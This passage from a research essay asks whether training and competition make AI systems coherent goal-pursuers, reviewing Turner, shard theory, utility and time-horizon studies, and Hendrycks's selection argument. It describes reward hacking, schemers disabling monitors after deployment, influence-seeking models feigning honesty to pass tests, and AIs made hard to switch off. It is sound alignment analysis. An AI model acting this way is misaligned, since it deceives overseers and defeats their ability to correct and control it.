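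The original proof covered only agents that never act at random and can see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. An agent that randomizes must still learn its environment, although the estimate from such an agent is less accurate and the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller class of goals is enough.

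Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent succeeds, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that it meets certain conditions of rationality. This makes the newer result unusually relevant to trained systems, which people select for success and which don't generally meet those conditions. The result also avoids Shah's problem with the twitching robot, because the robot would fail any demanding test of competence.

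But the theorem proves nothing about what the agent wants. In the model, somebody gives the agent its goal as an input each time. The same agent will steer towards a state or away from it, depending on its instruction. It doesn't need to prefer either instruction or want to keep the one it has. Richens and colleagues also say they have proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning.

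A world model makes a learned optimizer easier to build, because a search for good plans needs predictions of each plan's effects. With an accurate world model, a system could in principle work out how to achieve any well-defined objective, but the world model would not supply the objective.

### Why assume a fixed goal?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised this point in 2022, in a post asking why people assume that advanced AIs will optimize for fixed goals. Nostalgebraist complained that discussions of AI risk tend to picture a mind with two parts. One part contains all of the AI's abilities, including reasoning and learning. The other is a wrapper that directs those abilities towards a single fixed goal, which is the only thing the AI can't rethink.

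People are the most capable agents we know, and they don't seem to work like this. They reconsider what they want as they learn more, and they use the same intelligence for that as for everything else. The wrapper doesn't obviously add to the AI's abilities, which are all in the other part, so evidence that an AI is becoming more capable isn't evidence that it has a wrapper. The agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem supports the objection, because it can be as capable as its environment allows without having a goal of its own.

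One reply is that an agent will build the wrapper itself, for the same reason that Gandhi refused the pill. This reply relies on self-revision again, with all the conditions that self-revision requires. It also assumes that the agent regards a change of mind as a loss, but someone who wants to do what is right and isn't sure what that is has reason to stay open to correction.

Another reply is that a company that wants an AI system to run a project for a year has to give it an objective that lasts a year, and will train it to stick to that objective. This is a good reason to expect systems that keep a goal for the length of a task. But the goal may come from an instruction that the company can replace, and training on long tasks penalizes departures from the goal only when they make the system fail at the task. Such training gives the system no reason to resist a new instruction that replaces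 the old one.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that if training does produce fixed goals, reward usually won't be the main one, at least with policy-gradient methods like the one above. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

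In the formula, reward is a multiplier that sets how strongly a training step reinforces whatever led to an action. It doesn't put any idea of reward into the network. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the parts of the network that recognize trash and move the arm. If the robot later found out what the button does, and pressed it itself, it would turn into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is. A robot that cares about putting trash away has no reason to want that. Turner is applying the argument about Gandhi's pill to a system still in training.

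Turner agrees that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. If the agent is rewarded only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that want food and company.

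Turner also considers textbook theorems which guarantee that certain learning methods find the policy with the most reward. Where the theorems hold, an agent would learn to seek out a reward even on the other side of the world. But they hold only under conditions such as the agent trying every action. A real agent that did this would quickly destroy itself, so Turner doesn't think the theorems apply to real agents.

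The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He wrote that if a system understands the world well, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to do better than one that just tries to complete the task, so he expected gradient descent to favor the reward-seeking policy over time. Suppose completing the task earns the reward in 98 of 100 training tasks, and in the other two the person giving the rewards makes a mistake. A system that aims at the task earns 98 rewards, while one that aims at the reward and can predict the mistakes earns 100. Christiano thought this advantage would disappear only if completing the task and earning the reward matched perfectly in practice, an extremely strong condition.

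Steve Byrnes answered that the order of events matters. In the first few examples, the task and the reward may go together, and the agent might come to care about either or both. If it cares mainly about the task, and later understands its own situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Some other feature of training might also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

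The formula helps show where this disagreement lies. Without the two mistaken rewards, training cannot distinguish between the two systems, just as it could not correct the trade of C for A. Even with those two tasks included, training can reinforce the action that earns the mistaken reward only after the agent has tried it. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for a system that encounters many flawed rewards and experiments freely.

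It is also stronger for language models than for Turner's robot. Before reinforcement learning begins, they learn from an enormous amount of text, some of it about rewards, tests and how to please graders. If a model already considers how someone will score its answer, training can reinforce that. Turner noted in the essay that he had not tried to analyze systems that start out as language models.

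One of Hubinger's co-authors thought *Risks from Learned Optimization* already contained Turner's main point, since it had distinguished the learned objective from the one used in training. Turner replied that even calling reward an objective is misleading, because a reward function sets a schedule for reinforcement and doesn't express how good outcomes are. Their predictions about coherence need not differ, since a robot that wants only tidy floors could be as coherent as one that wants only reward.

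### Many values, each tied to a context

Turner and Quintin Pope developed a more general account, called shard theory, which does bear on coherence. A shard is an influence on an agent's decisions that past reinforcement has strengthened and that certain contexts activate. The sight of trash might activate one shard in the robot, a low battery another, and a person asking for help a third. The robot's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strong they are. On this view, a trained agent has many values and no single utility function that it applies everywhere.

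Shard theorists don't expect an agent to become a global utility maximizer even as it resolves conflicts among its values. For example, a person who notices that work is crowding out friendship may set aside an evening a week for friends. They can do this without deciding how many friendships a promotion is worth, and they might refuse a pill that would permanently settle that question.

Defenders of the older view reply with Omohundro's argument that an intelligent agent would repair its own preferences. Some add that even if an agent left its own values alone, it could build another system that maximizes a fixed utility function, as people might. Those who make this second reply concede the point about trained agents and place the danger in the systems those agents build.

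Training can also merge shards without any reflection if a single task covers the contexts of different shards. Suppose the robot has six minutes to put away as many objects as possible. Objects in the office take three minutes each, and those in the kitchen take one and a half. The robot has learned to tidy whatever room it is in until it has finished. If every training session is confined to one room, this habit doesn't reduce the number of objects it puts away. If sessions cover the whole house and start in the office, the robot puts away two objects when it could have put away four in the kitchen, so training favours a policy that compares the rooms.

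The same thing should happen wherever a task makes two values compete for the same time or money, so developers who train on long and varied tasks have a reason to expect fewer independent shards. But the robot might instead learn another habit, "start in the kitchen", and it would behave like a robot that compares rooms until someone moved the heavy objects. And if no task ever makes tidying compete with honesty, for example, the reward doesn't push the robot to weigh the two against each other.

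### Predicting motives from what training selects

Some recent work tries to predict an AI's motives from the whole selection process instead of asking only what the reward function measures. One example is the behavioral selection model. It treats an AI's motives as patterns of thought that compete for influence over what the AI does in deployment, when people are using it. A pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to during training cause the training process to keep it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original proposal, describes three kinds of pattern that would do well:

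- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and want influence in deployment because it would help them achieve that goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that worked in training, such as passing tests and saying things that please the user.

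If one way of behaving scores best in training, AIs with any of the three patterns will behave identically there, provided they are capable enough to find it. For example, they will all write a program that contains the expected answers to a test instead of solving the problem, if that earns a higher score. This is called reward hacking, and people can't tell from seeing an AI do it which of the three patterns the AI has.

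These patterns produce different behavior when the situation changes. A schemer behaves well until deployment gives it something larger to gain, and may then try to disable the systems that monitor it. A capable reward-seeker may find new ways to get its reward once they become available. A kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue a new strategy competently, because no single aim connects its habits.

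So systems with very different degrees of coherence can get the same training score. Selection on behaviour narrows the possibilities to patterns that score well, but it doesn't determine which of those patterns the AI has. That depends on factors such as which patterns are simplest for a network to represent and which it happens to learn first, as it did for the agents trading A, B and C.

The proposal's author thinks the model is useful mainly for the short to medium term, and concedes that it omits an important process: an AI may also change its motives by reflecting on them, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". The author expects cultural processes to matter too, once AIs are stable enough to take part in them. Present systems tend to fail at very long tasks, and their errors often build up. AIs with better memory, more communication between copies and deliberate control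 over their own learning could develop new motives after training. An account that began with selection in training therefore brings back self-revision as a second stage, which starts from whatever motives training produced.

To find out which pattern an AI has, researchers need situations in which the possible patterns would lead to different behaviour, and those mostly lie outside the training distribution. *From personas to intentions* criticizes existing studies of AI personas for concentrating on behaviour in familiar situations. If training improves a model's results on safety tests without changing its motives, the model can pass every test and still have the motives the tests were meant to detect.

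## What tests of trained models show about coherence

Few researchers have tried to distinguish a model that schemes from one that acts on a collection of habits. Most tests of coherence measure simpler things, three of which are easily confused: whether a model's stated choices fit a single ranking, whether its results stay the same when it repeats a task, and whether it works steadily towards one outcome over a long task. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

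### Stated choices that fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed language models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and put the options in both orders. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs where the model's preference seemed weak or that involved outcomes they had rarely tested.

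They then fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts how often the language model will choose x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. If its answers don't come close to any pattern of this kind, the utility model will predict them badly.

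In the largest models, less than 1% of triples were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Random choices would make a quarter of them circular, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons form a circle. More capable models also had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, more capable models gave each gamble a value closer to the average utility of its prizes, which is the value an expected utility maximizer would give it.

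These results come from 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, though an appendix lists 33 models for the whole study. The oldest, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, date from 2023. The newest, Llama 3.3 and a version of Grok 2, date from December 2024, so all the models were at least 22 months old by October 2026.

One of the study's findings is some evidence against coherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or some other sum after a delay. GPT-4o (May 2024) discounted delayed sums hyperbolically, which means it roughly divided a sum due in n months by 1 + kn, where k is a constant. More capable models fitted this curve more closely. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that the models give the long term considerable weight, but hyperbolic discounting is also a standard example of inconsistency over time. If k is 0.1, $1,500 in six months is worth about $938 now,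 so the agent takes $1,000 today. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $536 and $455, so the agent prefers the larger one. An agent that always used this curve would plan to wait for the $1,500, then take the $1,000 once it was available. The experiment didn't give a model the same choice at two dates, so it is unclear whether any of them would do this.

### Wording, order and conflicting rankings

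A model's answer to a forced choice can depend on more than the two options. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (July 2024). They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. The fitted utilities hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about the other models.

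The order of the options affected the answers more. In close comparisons, GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and it made the utility model fit much better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a model that chooses the same letter in both orders is indifferent between the outcomes but has to pick one.

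The better fit doesn't establish that, because a slight bias towards one letter would also decide close comparisons, and averaging would remove it too. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give a condition that exposes the bias. If both labels stand for the same alternative, each should get half the probability. A model that fails this condition tends to favour one label, though that tendency might still be how it expresses indifference.

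Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat the habit of favouring one position as a form of incoherence. They had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) to GPT 5.4 (early 2026), choose which questions to answer or which professional tasks to begin, and then made the models act on those choices. On the questions, more capable models made circular choices less often, with a correlation of −0.67. When Wang and colleagues left out the models that most favoured one position, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and a rank-based correlation was no longer statistically significant. With the same models left out, the correlation on the professional tasks was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

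Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, since a model whose preferences form a cycle is incoherent whatever the reason. That makes sense if the concern is that a trader could exploit the model. But to predict what the model will pursue, we need to know the reason, because a bias toward the letter "A" isn't a conflict between goals.

Some circular preferences remain after researchers control for all this. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models, the oldest from September 2024 and the newest from 2026. The models compared jokes, the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B (August 2025) chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than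 the athlete.

Suppose a model chooses between options by comparing their scores, each a fixed value plus random noise of the same kind. If it strongly prefers x to y and less strongly prefers y to z, it should prefer x to z at least as strongly as x to y. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. The utility model in *Utility Engineering* allows some violations because its noise can differ between outcomes. But it can't reproduce circular preferences like GPT-OSS 20B's, because in that model one outcome is usually chosen over another only if its average utility is higher.

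Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Bales's company board works in the same way. If a model answered at random as Alice, Bob or Carol, it would choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and would choose Y over Z and Z over X just as often, even though each answer came from a consistent ranking.

A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one ranking. On the car dilemmas, it took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe the choices of DeepSeek-R1 14B (January 2025), but only one for Gemma 4 31B (2026). It also took nearly five to describe the choices of OLMo 3 7B (November 2025) about the populations of cities, which are a matter of fact. So several rankings may sometimes reflect different ways of guessing instead of different values. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave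 as if they had several rankings.

Even when a model's preferences fit a single consistent ranking, they may have little effect on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied seven models dating from December 2025 or later. One ranking per topic predicted 94% of the choices they had not used to fit it. They then tried using these preferences as incentives for better work but, according to Wang and colleagues, found no reliable effect.

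Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs in a game where earning the most points brought a penalty. When the penalty was a loss of computing hardware, GPT-4o switched cleanly from one choice to the other. When the penalty was deletion, the choices of both GPT-4o and GPT-5 (August 2025) varied widely, with no stable switching point. Grace suggested that preferences have to show up in actions. If so, a ranking that appears only in a model's answers about its preferences is weak evidence of a goal.

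### The same task, attempted many times

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same tasks, usually at least 30 times each. They divided each model's error into bias, which remains after averaging the attempts, and variance, which comes from differences between them:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". For programming tasks, an attempt scores 1 if the code passes a test and 0 if it fails. The measure then works as follows for a single test:

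| Passes in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single test that the model sometimes fails, the share always equals the pass rate. A model that always fails therefore scores as perfectly coherent, while one that nearly always succeeds scores as very incoherent. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence. The measure describes the errors that remain, not how erratic the model is overall. It also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues the wrong goal from one that doesn't know the answer, because both fail the same way each time.

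Hägele and colleagues tested o3-mini (released January 2025), o4-mini and the Qwen3 family (both April 2025), and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but a much larger share of their error came from variance.

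Longer reasoning may not itself raise error-incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Perhaps an attempt that has already gone wrong tends to run longer.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, whose models have up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Variance made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions but a larger share on the hardest ones, though the result for hard questions was noisy. The pattern was clearer in small networks that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate, step by step, an optimizer searching for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

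Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. If a model has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, averaging five attempts cuts the variance to 0.05, and the variance's share of the error falls from 50% to 17%. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed the training objectives were sound. Many arguments about AI risk concern systems trained on flawed objectives, and Hägele and colleagues worry that the bias from such training could dominate as systems become more capable.

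### Why the two studies can both be right

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) reports that more capable models are more coherent, and *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.) reports that they sometimes aren't. The findings are compatible because *Utility Engineering* averages out the variation that *The Hot Mess of AI* measures.

Suppose a model chooses x over y 70% of the time, y over z 70% of the time, and x over z 85% of the time. These figures fit one utility function almost perfectly, so the model has a consistent ranking on average. But if someone asks each question once, the three answers will form a cycle about 15% of the time, such as x over y, y over z, and z over x.

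The studies also test different abilities. Choosing between two outcomes takes a one-letter answer, while repairing a program can take dozens of actions, any of which may go wrong. Even people who know exactly what they want can be unreliable at getting it.

### What long tasks show

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer time horizons.

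Even occasional lapses add up over a long task, so the trend is good evidence that newer models keep working towards a result for longer.

A model's time horizon is much weaker evidence of unified goals, because the goal of each task comes from outside the model, as it does for the agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem. If a model spent one day strengthening a program's security for one user and another day looking for ways to break it for someone else, success at either task would count towards its time horizon.

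A model's time horizon can grow just because the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a task consists of one-hour parts, and the model has to get every part right. If it succeeds at each part 94.4% of the time, it will complete half of its 12-hour tasks. If its success rate rises to 97.2%, it will complete half of its 24-hour tasks. The horizon doubles because the model makes half as many mistakes, which doesn't require any change in its aims.

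Researchers can test what a model is aiming at by changing its beliefs about which behaviour serves a particular aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes such a test on versions of gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) that researchers had trained to please either a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They gave each version synthetic documents saying, for example, that graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer another, then swapped the two preferences. Each version consistently followed the preferences of the authority it had learned to please. The test can therefore detect an aim deliberately trained into a model, but this result doesn't show that ordinary models have such an aim.

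### Before and after reinforcement learning

Large and small models differ in more than their training rewards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also had no access to the models as they were before later training. A better test compares versions of one model from different stages of training.

This is possible with OLMo 3 because its developers published intermediate versions. They trained the model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

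*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests successive versions of a model on the same 76 items and counts responses that resemble instrumental convergence, meaning they favour things such as resources or continued operation that would help with many goals. There were 19 such responses after the training on examples, 29 after the training on pairs, and 35 after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. By the end, there were only 9, and just 6 of those were on items that had produced such a response at the start. Because the count rose and then fell sharply during reinforcement learning, a test of any one version could have been misleading. The items also cover only one kind of response and do not measure whether the model's preferences fit together.

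*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) deals more directly with consistency across attempts. When reinforcement learning followed training on examples, the model became more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 32 attempts.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Given 32 attempts at each, it will solve nearly all of them. Suppose that after reinforcement learning it always solves 60 and never solves the other 40. It now does much better on a single attempt, but more attempts no longer help. In the terms Hägele and colleagues use, variance has gone from 20% of its error to none. The training has made both its successes and its failures more consistent.

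But when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, without first training it on examples, both success rates rose, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests one reason the starting point matters. In its simple simulated world, an agent has to learn to switch to a new action after a failure. The training method compares attempts within a group, so it can reinforce the new action only if some attempt succeeds with it. If the chance of that is one in 1,000 per attempt, about 8 of every 1,000 groups of eight will contain a success, but if it is one in 100,000, probably none will. The agent learned the action and became decisive when the number of successful groups was above a certain threshold, and otherwise kept its original habits. As with the trade that training never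 offers, the agent misses the experience it would need to learn from, but here its own behaviour is the cause.

The same researchers did a preliminary study of four versions of OLMo 3 7B. Later training made the model more likely to switch after a failure, as they expected, but it couldn't yet play whole games reliably enough for them to test the threshold. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares a model's behaviour on the same 100 programming tasks before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model explored more, though on a sizeable minority of tasks it worked more concisely. More exploration might mean that it pursues a solution more persistently or that it wanders more, and we can't tell which by counting its actions.

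These comparisons show that reinforcement learning can make a model's actions either more consistent or less consistent. None of them measures whether this training brings the model's preferences as a whole closer to a single utility function.

### Whether greater capability brings coherence

Some researchers doubt that capability and coherence increase together. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent. In a small survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, humans and organizations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group generally seemed less coherent to the second. But the rankings were impressions from about a dozen people, who may have known far more about the contradictions of famous people than about those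 of insects.

Another argument draws on how people improve themselves. To become more capable, a person might study, earn money or make useful friends, while becoming more coherent might take months of thinking about what they really want. These activities compete for time, and plenty of people become very successful without much of that reflection. A trained model, like a child, acquires a large tangle of habits before it can reflect on any of them, and learning more about the world may do little to untangle them.

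The main reply is that even if minds don't have to be coherent, a system has to be coherent to carry out tasks, because it won't finish a long project if it keeps working against itself. The argument is convincing about how a system behaves during a task, and the growth in time horizons supports it, but it doesn't show that the underlying model has one goal across all its tasks.

The coherence that developers need may also differ from the kind that matters most for risk. A useful agent has to stay on its task when a stranger tries to talk it into emptying its owner's bank account. It doesn't need to keep a secret aim consistent across thousands of separate conversations, so training for usefulness could improve the first ability without improving the second much.

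Even so, a capable system can be dangerous without a unified goal. A thousand runs of a model could each do serious damage while pursuing a different aim, though they would have less reason to work together than if they all had the same one.

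## Coherence from competition between AI systems and their developers

A training run shapes one model. After it ends, developers decide whether to release the model, customers decide whether to use it, and engineers decide what to reuse in the next one. These decisions drive competitive selection, a route to coherence that Grace named but did not work out in detail. Omohundro described part of this process when he said that markets remove the flaws competitors exploit.

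### How one system displaces another

Competitive selection requires that AI systems differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Engineers can produce the resemblance by copying a model's parameters, reusing its training data, or imitating its behaviour.

Suppose two systems start with equal use, and use of the first grows 10% faster per round, where a round might be a month. After t rounds, the first system's share of all use is

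1.1^t / (1 + 1.1^t)

The share is 66% after 7 rounds, 91% after 24 and 99% after 48. The second system may still have all its original users.

The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the first system grow faster. Suppose the two systems are shopping assistants. One has consistent preferences, while the other has circular preferences, so a trader can sometimes lead it round the circle and take its user's money. Three situations give very different results:

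| Situation | Growth of the consistent assistant relative to the circular one, per round | Consistent assistant's share after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice the losses, and some leave | 1.10 | 91% |
| Nobody offers the trades that complete a circle | 1.00 | 50% |
| Users notice the losses, but the circular assistant flatters them | 0.92 | 11% |

The last row shows what happens if flattery causes use of the circular assistant to grow 20% faster. The extra growth then more than makes up for the losses.

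Competition makes AI systems more coherent only if incoherence harms users in ways they notice, or uses up something the system needs. For example, a trading program that pays for its own computing could go bankrupt from incoherent trades even if nobody ever found out why.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment with bankruptcies of this kind. Language-model agents answered arithmetic problems in a market that rewarded either accuracy or short outputs. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a mutated copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a control condition, they chose the agent to copy at random from the whole population. The agents evolved undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward, although they had no opportunity to scheme or plan against each other. The researchers had designed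 the market to show that selecting for one trait can also produce another, so the experiment shows that this is possible but not how common it would be.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and individuals will want different ones.
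2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers will copy, modify or imitate what already works.
3. Some systems will spread faster than others.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI systems, and competition may make it stronger than their developers' safety measures.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, which helps a system spread at the expense of others.
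6. The mechanisms that sometimes produce altruism in nature will not protect people. Animals help those who can repay them or who share their genes, but very capable AIs would gain little from people and have no kinship with them.
7. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish, and if they are also more intelligent than people, people could lose control of the future.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the first three premises as the conditions for evolution by natural selection. These conditions are easy to meet, and Hendrycks applies them even to web browsers. The controversial step is from selection to selfishness.

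Hendrycks supports that step by comparing an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. If each earns 100 a month and the less scrupulous AI can earn another 120 illegally once a year, it earns 1,320 a year while its rival earns 1,200. If the two systems spread in proportion to their earnings, the less scrupulous one would account for 91% of use after 24 years. But if the authorities catch half of these crimes and impose a fine of 240, the expected gain from each crime is 120 − 0.5 × 240 = 0, and the advantage disappears. Whether selection favours the less scrupulous AI therefore depends on how well people enforce their laws.

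An AI can behave selfishly in Hendrycks's sense without having a selfish goal. He compares an AI that operators can easily switch off with one they rely on so heavily that switching it off would disrupt their work. Operators will tend to keep the AI they rely on, even if it has no preference about staying on. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour AIs that deliberately protect themselves and seek power. But systems that spread as a parasite does, through habits that happen to work, would also satisfy his premises, so the premises don't establish that the successful AIs will be coherent.

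### Influence-seeking patterns

Paul Christiano had made a related argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), but he started from systems that have an aim. He worried about patterns that try to expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. An AI that seeks influence has a reason to do well in training, because developers give more influence to systems that do well, so training would tend to keep such a pattern once it appeared.

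On balance, Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, though he didn't know how often. Far more goals would lead a system to seek influence than would match what its developers intend. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might roughly do what people want before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

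Christiano thought developers would have trouble getting rid of influence-seeking behavior. If they give more responsibility to models that seem honest and helpful, an influence-seeking model has a reason to seem that way. Their tests can catch it only while they understand the model better than the model understands the tests. Early on, such systems would mostly gain influence by being useful. Their incentives would change once people depended on automation so much that they couldn't recover from many systems failing at once. Christiano thought all this would apply whether the trial and error took place in training, through gradient descent, or in competition across a whole economy.

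*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which first proposed the model that sorts AIs into fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges, treats developers' own testing as a further stage of selection. An AI that cares only about reward may fail at this stage. If developers credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful, to see whether it accepts, it will accept, even though they will then try to train the tendency out of it. An AI that wants influence after release will decline, and the developers will release it. In this case, the testing favours an aim that is longer-term than reward.

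A kludge of narrow habits could also pass, particularly if developers use only a few reward functions and the habits cover all of them. Kludges do worse when the tasks keep changing, which favours AIs with a more general aim. But even an AI with the general aim of gaining influence would be consistent only about influence. It could keep circular preferences about anything that had little effect on its influence. This fits Grace's suspicion that competition mostly favours consistency about the resources a system needs to survive.

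### Rivals that exploit mistakes

The post *Agency and Coherence* explains why competition might remove incoherence more thoroughly than training does. It describes a hypothetical population of replicators with random reflexes. Some have reflexes that turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Others have reflexes that never lead back to an earlier situation, so they reach useful situations more reliably and leave more copies. In inanimate surroundings, a cycle of reflexes does harm only when its triggers happen to occur. Once the population includes coherent agents, they can seek out incoherent ones to exploit.

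The agent in the money pump loses 0.6 each time it goes round the circle. If chance brings the three offers together once in 1,000 rounds, the agent loses an average of 0.0006 per round. A rival that knows the agent's preferences can make the offers every round, so the pressure is 1,000 times as strong. Developers generally train a model by itself, so it faces something closer to the weaker pressure, though according to the post this can build up over enough training. The stronger pressure also depends on rivals finding the flaw, and if Bales is right, they will often do better by lying.

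A commenter on the post objected that coherence may take time. Suppose a coherent agent needs 1 second per step, while a faster one needs 0.99 seconds but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If one mistake loses the race, the faster agent wins whenever it makes none. Its chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake is just over 50%, so it wins most races of that length or shorter. Over 680 steps its chance is only about 0.1%. If a mistake only means repeating the step, the two agents take the same time on average, however long the race is.

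Competition on short tasks may therefore favour the less coherent agent. The commenter accepted that this changes once a coherent agent can exploit the less coherent agent's mistakes. But they pointed out that such an agent has to evolve first, and faster, less careful agents may be winning in the meantime.

### The domestication objection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that we can infer little from this about whether AIs will be selfish. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have often chosen meek, obedient animals and killed those that attacked people. Other breeders chose dogs that were good at fighting, so whether domestication produces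 safe animals depends on what the breeders want.

On this account, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems still meet that standard, because GPT-5 didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with slight changes. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival companies and redesign systems in large leaps, which makes AI development less like evolution in nature, where small changes accumulate within separate lineages.

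AIs now do part of this work themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) argues that as they do more of it, an AI's traits will increasingly depend on how well its predecessors designed and spread their descendants. But at least initially, people would decide which systems receive computing resources, and so which lineages grow.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also supports the domestication view. It predicts that because people select AI for usefulness, AI will become submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering, and may confirm its users' unrealistic beliefs. Such selection could even favor inconsistency. An assistant that tells one user a tax is fair and another that it is unfair may keep both as users. Its stated opinions contradict each other, but a single aim of pleasing users would explain both.

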